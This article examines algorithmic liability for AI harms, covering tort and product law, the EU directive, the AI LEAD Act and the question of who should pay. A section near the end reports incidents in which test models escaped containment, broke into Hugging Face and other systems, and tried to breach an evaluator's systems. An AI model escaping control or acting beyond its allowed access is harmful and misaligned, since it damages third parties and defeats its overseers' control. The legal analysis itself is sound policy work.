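# Algorithmic liability as a way to give society time to build defences against AI harms

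## The proposal and the law it builds on

Algorithmic liability is a legal duty to pay for the harm that an AI system does. The duty falls on the system's developer, deployer or user, and the injured person does not have to show that the system was a defective product. The usual argument for such a duty is that it compensates people who have been harmed and gives companies a reason to be careful. Some people hope it would also give everyone else time to prepare, because companies would delay some releases of dangerous capabilities if those releases became expensive enough.

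In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. AI capabilities spread faster than people build defences against them. (Defences are technical and institutional measures that reduce the harm a capability can do, such as patched software or trained regulators.)
2. If developers and deployers have to pay for harm, an early release costs them more.
3. They therefore delay some releases and narrow others, for instance by giving access to fewer people.
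4. Defences improve in the meantime.

Whether an early release would cost more depends on legal detail and on money, which are covered in the sections on product liability, on who would be liable, on what developers and deployers would have to do, and on whether the damages could be paid. The sections on the release decision and on earlier technologies examine whether a higher expected bill causes delay. The argument assumes a race between capabilities and defences at the start and depends on it again at the end. The section on usable time discusses that race.

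### A house near a blasting site

Tort law lets someone who suffers harm sue whoever caused it. In the United States and other common-law countries, judges have made most of it case by case, and it covers new technologies by default, before any legislature has acted. Rock blasting is a good example of how it works.

In September 2004, Maine Drilling & Blasting told Vera Dyer, of Prospect, Maine, that it would soon blast rock near her home for a new bridge and its access roads. It blasted more than 100 times over the next ten months, at its closest about 100 feet from the house. By early spring, two of her sons had noticed that the middle of the basement floor had dropped as much as three inches, a supporting beam was sagging, and new cracks ran across the concrete. The family sued, and Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)* reprints the 2009 ruling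 of Maine's highest court in the case.

An ordinary claim of this kind is brought in negligence, which makes people liable only if they took less than reasonable care. It has four parts. The company must have owed the Dyers a duty of care, which is hardly in doubt for someone setting off explosives beside a home. It must have breached that duty, and the standard used here was a set of vibration limits from the U.S. Bureau of Mines, which six of the blasts slightly exceeded. The breach must have caused the harm, and there must be actual damage, in this case the sunken floor. Causation was the hardest part for the Dyers to prove. Their own expert acknowledged that basements in Maine crack anyway from temperature, ground water and settling, and the trial judge threw the case out for lack of evidence that the blasting was responsible.

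The higher court revived the case and changed the rule. The expert had testified that if the house stood on loose fill, its floor could settle even when every blast stayed within the Bureau's limits. A perfectly careful blaster could therefore damage a neighbour's basement, and under negligence the neighbour would bear the loss. So the judges adopted strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, under which whoever carries on the activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. At least forty-one states already had some form of that rule for blasting. Strict liability spares the injured person from proving a breach, but the Dyers still had to prove causation, and the lower court still had to decide whether this particular blasting counted as abnormally dangerous.

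The Maine judges gave two reasons for the change, which match the two purposes usually assigned to tort law. The first was compensation, on the view that the people who benefit from blasting should bear its costs, rather than "an unfortunate neighbor". The second was deterrence, since a blaster who expects to pay for every cracked floor has a reason to cause less damage. The argument that liability gives society time to build defences rests entirely on deterrence, because compensation comes after the harm, so any delay has to come from companies that expect to pay it.

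New York's highest court had made the same move forty years earlier. In *Spano v. Perini Corp*, Chief Judge Fuld (1969) wrote for a unanimous court about a Brooklyn garage wrecked on a day when contractors set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet away. The owner did not try to prove that the contractors had been careless. In an 1893 precedent, the court had refused to hold careful blasters liable, reasoning that liability would in effect stop them from improving their land. Fuld thought this reasoning was confused, because the question was "who should bear the cost of any resulting damage", not whether the blasting could go ahead. Liability for AI harms likewise forbids nothing, so a company that expects to earn more from a release than it will pay in damages can go ahead on the day it planned.

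### From dynamite to AI systems

The blasting cases each set a company against a neighbour. An AI system usually involves more parties. The developer is the organisation that trains or builds the system. The deployer, which may be the same company, runs it or offers it to others. The user applies it to a task. A third party is someone who neither bought nor used the system but is harmed by it, as the Dyers were by blasting.

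In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a company that releases a general-purpose model. A user tells the model to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The account holders could sue the developer for failing to guard against such behaviour, and the three authors think it plausible that the account holders would win under existing law. They also describe obstacles to liability. Someone whose login details are stolen may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system. And where a criminal uses a model deliberately, judges tend not to hold the developer liable if the misuse was unforeseeable, but courts differ on what counts as unforeseeable. American states already disagree about when gun makers should be liable for shootings, and the authors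 expect similar disagreement over AI.

A deeper problem with relying on negligence law for delay is that judges seldom ask whether the defendant should have been doing the activity at all, as the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024). If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people on the road. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, so a developer that runs the standard tests before release would probably not be liable if someone got round the safeguards and used the model for a huge scam, even if its own engineers had doubted that the safeguards would hold.

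Economists would say that negligence mostly affects the care level, meaning how much a company spends on making each use safer. It has much less effect on the activity level, meaning how much, how widely and how soon anyone uses the system, which is what a delay changes. Under negligence, a developer can do the expected tests and then release on schedule. Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm the system causes despite those tests, so the remaining risk becomes a cost of releasing it. This is why Weil wants the law to treat frontier AI as it treats dynamite or a pet tiger.

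Judges are unlikely to extend strict liability to AI by themselves. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the standard American summary of the subject, an abnormally dangerous activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be "one of common usage" (reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*). Shavell (2024) calls the common-usage condition a serious policy mistake, because it leaves every common dangerous activity outside strict liability. The condition is hard to apply to AI, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models but using them is common. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing and releasing such models could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous. They add that courts are reluctant to lengthen the list of such activities, and typically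 refuse to apply the rule to the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's hands.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that ordinary negligence is still the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, and thinks it should remain the main one because a powerful model also does good that its developer is never paid for. Suppose a company publishes a model that is very good at finding security holes. Some attackers will use it, but defenders may gain more. A jury in a negligence case can weigh that benefit, whereas under strict liability the developer would pay for the attacks and get no credit for the defence. This is a serious problem for the time-buying argument, because the form of liability most likely to cause delay could also hold back some of the tools people would need during the delay.

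### Where the idea came from

Writing on liability for artificial agents predates today's models. Ramakrishnan cites a 1996 article on the subject by Curtis Karnow and a 2016 article in which Matthew Scherer argued that strict liability should ordinarily apply to any AI that a dedicated agency had not certified as safe. The idea that liability could give society time to build defences is more recent. Several writers supplied parts of it without quite making the same argument.

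*First, Do No Harm* (Pfeiffer, 2023) starts from the complaint that technology moves faster than policy. Pfeiffer, a policy fellow at Rutgers University with a long career in New Jersey local government, thought a new federal approval agency would take too long to staff and would severely slow innovation. He proposed widening existing law instead. Developers would have a duty to foresee and prevent "algorithmic harm", and courts would treat such harm as a type of product defect. Developers who had followed the best practices of the day would have a safe harbour (protection from liability for those who meet a stated standard), which would give them reduced penalties and time to fix the fault. Insurers would do much of the enforcement by refusing to cover companies that could not document their precautions, as they had begun to do with cybersecurity.

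Pfeiffer accepted that this would delay some products and lead companies to abandon others. A shorter version of the proposal includes Pfeiffer's welcome for the delay: "We should slow down a bit, and stop breaking things." But Pfeiffer intended the extra months for the developer's own testing, and did not suggest that anyone else would use them to build defences.

Writing in the online magazine *Lawfare* in May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues addressed a different gap. The United States had little regulation of frontier AI and no clear prospect of more, and they argued that tort law could act as a stopgap because it was already in force. Liability would apply while companies waited for regulation, without making that wait any longer. If they had to pick one, they would choose regulation over tort law. They also note that tort law is slow. Several years or even decades can pass between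 a claim and a final judgment, and most claims settle first, leaving no new rule. But they allow that the threat of a long lawsuit can change a company's behaviour well before any judge rules.

Weil came closest to the delay step. Weil wrote that when the best available safeguards are still not good enough, the responsible course may be not to deploy a model until they improve, and that strict liability would give a company a financial reason to wait. Where a system's benefits clearly outweigh its risks, Weil expected companies to carry on at roughly the same pace. Again, though, the delay was meant to give developers time to improve their own safety techniques, not to give hospitals, banks or power companies time to improve their defences.

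The concern with society's defences comes from Vitalik Buterin's *d/acc* (2025). Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had been arguing for "differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that help attackers. The objection he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said this would be a fine plan if there were fifty years to carry it out, but if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence three years after that, speeding up the good was not enough and somebody also had to "slow down the bad".

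Buterin first proposed liability for users and deployers as well as developers. Liability had the advantage of not depending on guesses about what future AI will look like. A 2024 California bill identified dangerous models partly by a training cost threshold of $100 million, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. A rule based on harm would not have become outdated so quickly. Buterin's fallback, if liability proved too weak, was a temporary worldwide cut in computing power.

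Buterin said that this cut in computing power would "buy more time for humanity to prepare", whereas liability would push people to adopt defences and take them seriously. He comes closer to the time-buying argument for liability in a later passage, where he calls both measures "temporary stopgaps" because whatever a supercomputer can do today a laptop will probably do five years later. He concludes that there must be "something more stable to buy time for". This makes liability a temporary measure until defences exist, but does not explain how a duty to pay would delay a dangerous capability. The claim that liability buys time therefore extends Buterin's essay, using arguments like Pfeiffer's and Weil's to explain the delay.

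### What the term covers

"Algorithmic liability" has no settled legal meaning, and the range of harms it might cover varies widely. Pfeiffer's definition of algorithmic harm, which ChatGPT drafted and Pfeiffer reviewed, includes any unintended negative effect or bias arising from an algorithm, from a self-driving car crash to an unfair credit score or a social media echo chamber. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, limits its own AI project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, to bodily injury and property damage. Mark Geistfeld, one of the two scholars leading the project, says in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that there were not yet enough decided cases to restate when it began in 2024. The Principles were still in draft when the project's advisers met in June 2026.

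English lawyers are at a similar stage. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the taskforce was taking comments until February 2026 on questions including whether a person can be liable for harm from AI without being at fault. The taskforce starts from the premise that an AI system is not a legal person, so a human being or an organisation must pay any damages.

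The definition at the start of this section deliberately leaves two of these points open. It includes both negligence and strict liability, and it does not specify which harms count. It excludes fines and licences, under which the company answers to the state rather than to the person it has hurt. It also differs from product liability, the duty of a maker or seller to pay for harm from a defective product, because an AI system can do a lot of damage while working exactly as its developer designed it.

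## How algorithmic liability differs from product liability

A product liability claimant has to show that the item was a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the harm, and that the law awards damages for that kind of harm. Judges developed these requirements for goods like cars, bottles and power tools, and some of these requirements fit a trained model badly. Algorithmic liability does not require a product or a defect, so the claimant starts from what the AI system did.

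### Is it a product?

In the nineteenth century, someone hurt by a faulty product could usually sue only the person who had sold it to them. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how new technology gradually led courts to abandon that rule. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, New York's highest court let injured motorists sue the car maker as well as the dealer. By the middle of the twentieth century, courts were holding the makers of mass-produced goods strictly liable for defects, partly because outsiders were unlikely to find out what had gone wrong inside a factory. Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks AI fits the same pattern.

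Product liability does not cover services. A doctor or an architect, for example, exercises judgement for one client and is liable only for carelessness. Software can look like either a product or a service. The *Restatement* treats mass-market software as a good and custom software as a service. On that view, the public version of ChatGPT is a product, but an agent trained further on one law firm's files may not be.

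Product liability is even harder to apply to information. One federal appeals court rejected product liability claims against the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* by readers who fell severely ill after relying on it, because the contents of a book are ideas. Yet courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. It is unclear whether a chatbot's advice on mushrooms is more like the book or the charts. Sharkey argues that judges should ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply, especially mass production and the risk of widespread harm, rather than whether an item is tangible.

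In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida issued the first major ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of speech ruled out liability (George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces the argument). The judge let the case go ahead and held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. That distinction is difficult to apply to a language model, because the harm comes from words that the design produces. The judge ruled before any trial and did not decide whether the app was defective. No appeal court will review the ruling, since the company and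 Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, as Ramakrishnan notes.

Other American rulings differ on whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is one. In 2023, a federal judge in California allowed product liability claims over particular features of social media platforms, such as endless feeds, but a California state judge ruled that the platforms were not products, leaving the claimants with only negligence claims. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled the question for software in general. On 25 March 2026, a jury found for the plaintiff in a case that Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes as applying product liability logic to algorithmic design. The same law firm treats *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a suit filed that month, as a case about services. The insurer alleges that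 ChatGPT helped someone without a lawyer to abuse the courts and practised law without a licence.

### Was it defective?

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the maker's own design, as when a hairline crack makes one Coca-Cola bottle explode. It has a design defect when the design itself is dangerous, and a warning defect when users aren't told about a risk that is not obvious.

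Manufacturing defects attract the strictest liability, but this is of little use to people suing AI developers. Customers of a public chatbot all get the same underlying model, so any flaw in it is normally in every copy, and plaintiffs have to argue that the design is defective instead.

Courts at first used a consumer-expectation test, under which a product's design is defective if an ordinary consumer would consider it unreasonably dangerous. Most now prefer to weigh the design's risks against its benefits. The 1998 *Restatement* went further by requiring the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning one that the maker could have adopted at the time and that would have reduced the danger while keeping the benefits. Sharkey says few states have adopted that requirement in full, but the feasibility and cost of an alternative also matter under the looser versions.

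The reasoning is easiest to see with a power saw. Suppose one saw in 10,000 causes a $100,000 injury, and a $5 guard would prevent it. The expected harm is $10 a saw, which is more than the guard costs, so the saw without a guard is defective. In general, the alternative is worth adopting when

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where C is its extra cost per unit, including any usefulness lost, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of injury with the actual and the alternative design, and L is the size of the loss.

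An engineer can quantify all of these for a saw, but for an AI model p₁ is usually unknown. The alternative may be the same model trained on different data, and nobody can be confident how it would have behaved in the conversation that went wrong without training and testing it. It might also have become worse at other tasks, which would count towards C. Ramakrishnan objects more basically that developers do not design a model's parameters in the ordinary sense, because an automated process of trial and error finds them. A claimant can fairly call the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) part of its design, and object that it told the model to try too hard to please users. But if the complaint is that the developer tested too little and missed a dangerous tendency, asking a jury about "an alternative design" is an indirect way of asking whether the developer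 tested enough.

Sharkey, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, answers that claimants can cite choices about training data and testing as evidence in a product case. That is true, and many real complaints concern features around the model, such as a missing age check, where the alternative design is obvious. But the test still misses some cases. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a very capable model to a customer who is plainly not competent to use it safely. The model works as intended, and no redesign would have helped, because the developer's mistake was giving the model to that customer.

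The consumer-expectation test does not require plaintiffs to identify an alternative design, and it works well when a model's behaviour is outrageous, because people do not expect a sales agent to defraud them or a chatbot to confirm a psychotic delusion. It is less clear what people expect when the failure is ordinary, especially after years of news stories about chatbots inventing facts. The California state judge in the social media litigation pointed out that users experience a platform in different ways, so they have no shared expectation for a court to apply.

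Bystanders have a worse problem, because they may have no expectations of the product. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives*, a 1998 ruling on a claim against a fertiliser maker whose product a bomber had turned into a weapon. The court dismissed the claim because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. If a criminal used an AI model to rob a bank, a customer's claim could fail for the same reason, since the model did exactly what its user wanted. This is a serious weakness in product liability as a way to buy time, because the harms that most need new defences often fall on people who never used the system.

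Warnings are the easiest of the three for a developer to handle. It can add one without delaying a release, and a third party will never read it. But under the *Restatement*, a seller who learns of a substantial risk after the sale may have to warn about it then. Sharkey argues that a developer therefore cannot just test a model before release and then stop paying attention to it.

### Did the defect cause a harm that counts?

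The claimant has to connect the injury to the defect, not just to the product. If the alleged defect is a weak safeguard, the claimant has to show that a better one would have stopped this user on this occasion. Ramakrishnan thinks this is less of an obstacle than it looks, because courts often relax the standard of proof when the defendant's fault is clear. For instance, when a maker fails to give a warning, many courts presume that the user would have followed one. Sometimes a court can also infer fault from the event itself, without examining the software. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026)).

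The last step excludes more AI harms than the other three. American product liability law covers harm to people or property. It generally excludes pure financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage, and it compensates distress without physical injury only in limited circumstances. A driver hit by an autonomous lorry can claim for a broken leg and the wages lost while it heals, but a shopkeeper who loses a day's trade because the crash closed the road normally can't claim for that loss.

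### The new European directive

European law goes further on several of these points. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, number 2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly covers software, whether or not it is built into a physical device. According to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024), this includes AI systems and software used over the internet. AI developers count as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out. Manufacturers are liable for defects regardless of fault, and the basic test is whether the product is as safe as a person is entitled to expect. Ramakrishnan thinks this wording, which dates from the 1985 rules, suits bystanders better than the American test because "a person" need not be a consumer.

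The directive expands the list of recoverable harms to include medically recognised psychological injury and, by removing a €500 threshold, property damage of any amount. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that people can also claim for lost data. But the exclusions matter a great deal for AI. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, and its preamble says that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. The draft article in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* provides compensation for "any natural person" who suffers damage, which leaves out companies.

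The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states had until 9 December to write them into national law, and many were going to miss that deadline. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no publicly known progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) found that Austria still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline. A directive instructs governments to change their law and generally gives an injured person no direct claim against a company, so people in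 the late countries will mostly have to rely on the old rules for now.

Even where states have acted, their rules differ in a way that affects AI. The development risk defence lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it released the product. Germany keeps this defence for software, while Finland has long excluded it and will continue to do so. A developer whose model has a capability that no existing test could have revealed might therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany.

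### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in 2025, would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying every AI system as one under federal law. It would create four claims against developers: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, and strict liability for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

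The drafting deals with several of the difficulties above. "Design" would include the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning, and even "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. This addresses the objection that nobody designs a model's parameters. Harm would include financial and reputational injury and emotional distress, far more than product law normally allows. A court could infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause. Claimants alleging a bad design would still need to show a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

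The bill also keeps the idea that whether a product is defective depends on its condition when it changes hands. Both the strict liability claim and the alternative-design test concern the product "at the time of sale or distribution". The bill defines "developer" to include someone who builds a system purely for their own use, but it is not obvious how anyone could bring either claim against a developer who has sold and distributed nothing.

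### Where the two regimes diverge

The table compares product liability with algorithmic liability as defined at the start. Algorithmic liability, in the right-hand column, is a category of rules rather than a single law in force. The negligence version largely exists already, but the strict version would need legislation in most places.

| | Product liability | Algorithmic liability |
|---|---|---|
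| Trigger | A defect in the product | A harmful act of the system; the negligence version also requires carelessness by the defendant |
| Need for a sale | Yes in the US, or another commercial distribution; the EU also covers products "put into service" | None |
| Services | Mostly outside in the US; the EU includes software as a service | Inside |
| Later changes in behaviour | US courts look mainly at the product as sold, with a continuing duty to warn; the EU adds updates, and missing security updates, while the maker keeps control | Inside, whenever the behaviour first appears |
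| Bystanders | They can sue, but American tests favour the consumer's point of view | They can sue on the same footing as users |
| Internal testing | Outside in the US; doubtful in the EU | Inside |
| Pure financial loss | Generally outside; the AI LEAD Act would include it | Mostly outside under present negligence law; a statute could include it |
| Discrimination | Not enough by itself in the EU; a poor fit for US defect law | Depends on the statute; separate anti-discrimination laws may apply |
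| Small losses to many people | Seldom worth a claim | Seldom worth a claim |

Because American product law requires a sale, it also doesn't cover some situations other than laboratory accidents. Ramakrishnan's examples are a thief stealing a poorly guarded model, a spy intercepting one on its way to a government tester, and a developer giving private access to a partner whose staff include a criminal. Product law almost certainly doesn't cover a developer that publishes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with no commercial motive, either. Negligence law can cover all of these cases.

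Product liability's gap over open-weight models is a particular problem if the aim is to give society time to build defences. Product liability can deter a developer from selling a dangerous model, but the developer may face no liability for giving the same model away, and no one can recall the copies afterwards. It also gives a company no reason to hold back a system that it uses only in-house.

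Algorithmic liability also has gaps. If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, present American negligence law may give the customer nothing, even if the developer was careless, because the duty to avoid causing purely financial loss is narrow. The same is true of severe distress without physical injury. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by recognising a duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be torts or crimes if a person did them. Some courts may be willing, but until they do so, the wide definition of algorithmic liability will include harms that ordinary negligence law does not cover.

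Algorithmic liability looks at what a system does, which can make discrimination claims easier to frame than under product liability. Patients in the United States have sued health insurers, alleging that AI systems improperly denied care that their doctors had recommended. The patients did not buy the software, and it may have worked exactly as the insurers wished. If a system like this turned down one ethnic group more often than another, a claimant would have trouble calling that a product defect, but could easily describe it as a harmful act of the system. Whether the claimant could recover damages would still depend on which harms the legislature had listed in the statute.

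### Harms that nobody can sue over

Some harms leave no one who could practically sue under either regime. According to Axios, a man in Australia left it to his AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservation system and took another customer's place. That customer was wronged, but no lawyer would take the case.

A claim is worth bringing only if the damages, multiplied by the chance of winning, exceed the cost of the suit. Suppose an AI system overcharges ten million people by $2 each. The total harm is $20 million, but each victim would have to spend far more than $2 to recover the money, and many will never notice the loss. If the developer expects nobody to sue, liability gives it no reason to wait. Class actions can pool such losses when the victims' situations are similar enough. Under the AI LEAD Act, an attorney general could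 also recover damages for individuals, which is probably more reliable when most victims do not know they were harmed.

Pooling claims does not help when the loss falls on the public in general. If AI-written text makes it harder for everyone to tell what is true, no individual can identify or measure a loss of their own. Pfeiffer counted social media echo chambers as algorithmic harm, but a court could not easily decide who should receive compensation for them.

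Both forms of liability also leave out near misses, because tort law compensates damage and a failed attempt may cause none. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had tried to breach the institute's own evaluation systems during a test (Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). Such incidents are among the most useful warnings society could get while it still has time to build defences.

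### The Hugging Face break-in

That same month, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse. The models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the number of agents involved at 700. *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) reports that the agents downloaded private code and data and made some of it publicly accessible.

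An American product liability claim by Hugging Face would fail almost at once, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the copies that caused the harm. It was running them for its own purposes, and it makes no difference whether customers could buy another version of one of the models. A court might follow *Garcia* and accept that a language model can be a product, but the claim would still require a sale or distribution.

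Even if a court overlooked that, Hugging Face would have to say what was defective. The models were good at breaking into computers, but the test was meant to measure that ability, and their refusals had been weakened intentionally. The obvious failing was that OpenAI did not keep them contained, which concerns how a company ran an experiment more than how it designed a product. The harm may not qualify either, because copying files does not destroy them, and much of what a company spends on investigating and repairing a breach is financial loss.

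The European directive would not have helped Hugging Face either, because it did not yet apply in July and it compensates only natural persons. An individual whose private files were on the platform could not recover for the breach of privacy alone. A European claimant might be able to argue that "put into service" covers in-house use, but would still have to show one of the kinds of damage the directive lists.

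The AI LEAD Act is more promising in some respects. OpenAI would be a developer even of a system for its own use, and financial and reputational injury would count. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the law would also cover harm from before its enactment if the suit came afterwards. However, the design and strict liability claims both refer back to the time of sale or distribution. And although the liability sections are headed "harm to business or consumer", only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals may sue. Read literally, this means Hugging Face could not bring the claim in its own name.

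Under algorithmic liability, it does not matter that there was no sale and no defect. In a negligence case, the main question would be whether OpenAI took reasonable care over the test. Causation is often the hardest part to prove, but it is simple here because OpenAI has acknowledged that its models carried out the attack. OpenAI could argue that the attack was unforeseeable because nobody had seen one like it before. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks the next company will not have that defence, since proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" (eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). Anthropic has already disclosed that three of its models broke into three websites during tests.

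The claim could still fail because the duty to avoid causing financial loss is narrow. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that the intrusion damaged its property, or that OpenAI owed it a duty of the kind Ramakrishnan proposes. This would be much easier if a human employee of OpenAI had broken in. Weil observed after the incident that OpenAI would then be liable, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now.

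Strict liability would remove the need to argue about whether a developer took enough care, and the incident brought new calls for it. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating the break-in as though OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face, while Tech Policy Press published a case for classing advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting. But the blasting rule fits this incident poorly, because it concerns activities with a high risk of physical harm, and Hugging Face lost control over code and data. Calo also doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers as long as the courts regard the technology as socially useful. A legislature could enact a strict liability rule that covers financial loss, which would give Hugging Face a straightforward claim. OpenAI and its competitors would then have to consider the cost of an escape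 before each dangerous test, well before deciding whether to release a model.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that the company would not sue OpenAI for the moment and that Congress should change the law (the next section covers the bills that followed). Other possible claimants have small or unusual losses. LawAI reports that OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki to use as a message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and got into a non-public Australian government portal. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face incident. If they act under consumer-protection or computer-crime law, OpenAI may pay penalties to the states without compensating Hugging Face for the break-in.

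## Who would be liable

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had built them, was running them and had given them their task. In most incidents, those roles belong to different parties. Suppose one company trains a model, a second builds it into a travel-booking agent, and a customer asks the agent for a cheap flight. If the agent hacks an airline to get one, the law has to specify which of them compensates the airline, or how they split the cost.

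A common answer is to hold the "least cost avoider" liable, meaning whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If liability is also meant to buy time, it matters whether it falls on whoever decides when a capability becomes available. Holding someone else liable may make use of the capability safer without delaying its release.

### Users

In *d/acc*, Buterin argues that holding users liable creates the best incentives. How a developer builds a model often has no clear link to how people use it, whereas "the user decides exactly how the AI is used". He also expects user liability to influence what companies build, because users who have to pay for an AI's actions will prefer systems that follow instructions closely over systems that pursue their own goals. He worries that liable developers might protect themselves by keeping their models closed, checking and monitoring their customers,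 or refusing to serve whole regions.

The usual objection to holding users liable is that many have little money and some are anonymous, so nobody may be able to pay for a catastrophe. Buterin accepts this but thinks people overstate it, because the average customer of an AI developer is big enough to be worth suing. A bank that expected to pay for its agent's frauds would buy a different agent or insist that the developer cover the claims, so some of the pressure would reach the developer. That pressure depends on customers taking lawsuits seriously, so it would be much weaker from a criminal who plans to disappear and pays the developer a few dollars a month.

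Pearson (2026), in a comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues for nearly the opposite rule, which would shield end users from negligence claims because AI models are complex, unpredictable and quick to change. That seems fair to someone who asks for a cheap flight and has no practical way of knowing that the agent will hack an airline, but much less fair to the airline if the developer is protected too.

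If users were liable, they would probably supervise agents more closely and give them fewer tasks. But they would start only after the release, and the developer would delay the release only if it expected to lose many customers.

### Deployers

A deployer decides who gets access to a system, which tools it can use and what it may do without asking. It can also monitor the system and switch it off. Many deployers are companies with money, so a deployer that expected to pay for harm would have reason to cut an agent's permissions, turn away risky customers or wait for a safer model.

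In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier, a security expert, writes that the ruling treats Google more like a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints, than a phone company, which is not liable for what callers say. Google had both developed and deployed the system, so the court did not have to decide which of the two roles carries liability.

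That choice is harder when the deployer is a small firm using someone else's model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto small providers and startups that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. A small firm that declines to use the model still cannot keep it off the market.

### Developers

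The developer chooses the training data, the tests, the safeguards and the release date, and is the only potentially liable party that can delay a capability for everyone. Large developers also have far more money than most of their customers. Buterin therefore accepts liability for developers and deployers as well as users, arguing that somebody with the resources to take care needs a reason to do so. He describes this liability as a kind of tax on control. A company may build things it does not control, but if it does control them, it must use some of that control for the public's purposes.

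The venture capital firm a16z would mostly shield developers from liability. It has a financial interest in the question because it invests in startups, which it says heavy liability would hurt. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the firm proposes a rebuttable presumption that users are liable for outputs they prompt. A court would assume that the user is responsible unless the claimant showed, for instance, that the developer had intentionally designed the product for wrongdoing.

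The firm concedes that developers are better placed than users to change a system's design, but objects that the changes would be too broad. Suppose an application refuses to produce illegal content but can be made to do so through repeated manipulation. To bring that risk close to zero, its provider might block whole categories of question or allow only generic answers, which would make the tool much less useful to everyone else. This is a real drawback, and a good reason to ask how hard a user worked to get round the safeguards. The argument is weak when agents do harm nobody asked for, because there is no guilty user to sue.

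### Owners of hijacked equipment

Buterin's most unusual suggestion is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for example by hacking it, in the process of doing something catastrophic. Under this rule, if OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's servers to attack a hospital, Hugging Face might have had to pay the hospital. The owner controls its passwords, updates and network design, and would presumably spend more on them if it were liable. Buterin wanted a broad incentive to secure the world's computing and biological infrastructure. Unlike the other options, this one would lead owners to spend directly on defences, without needing any delay.

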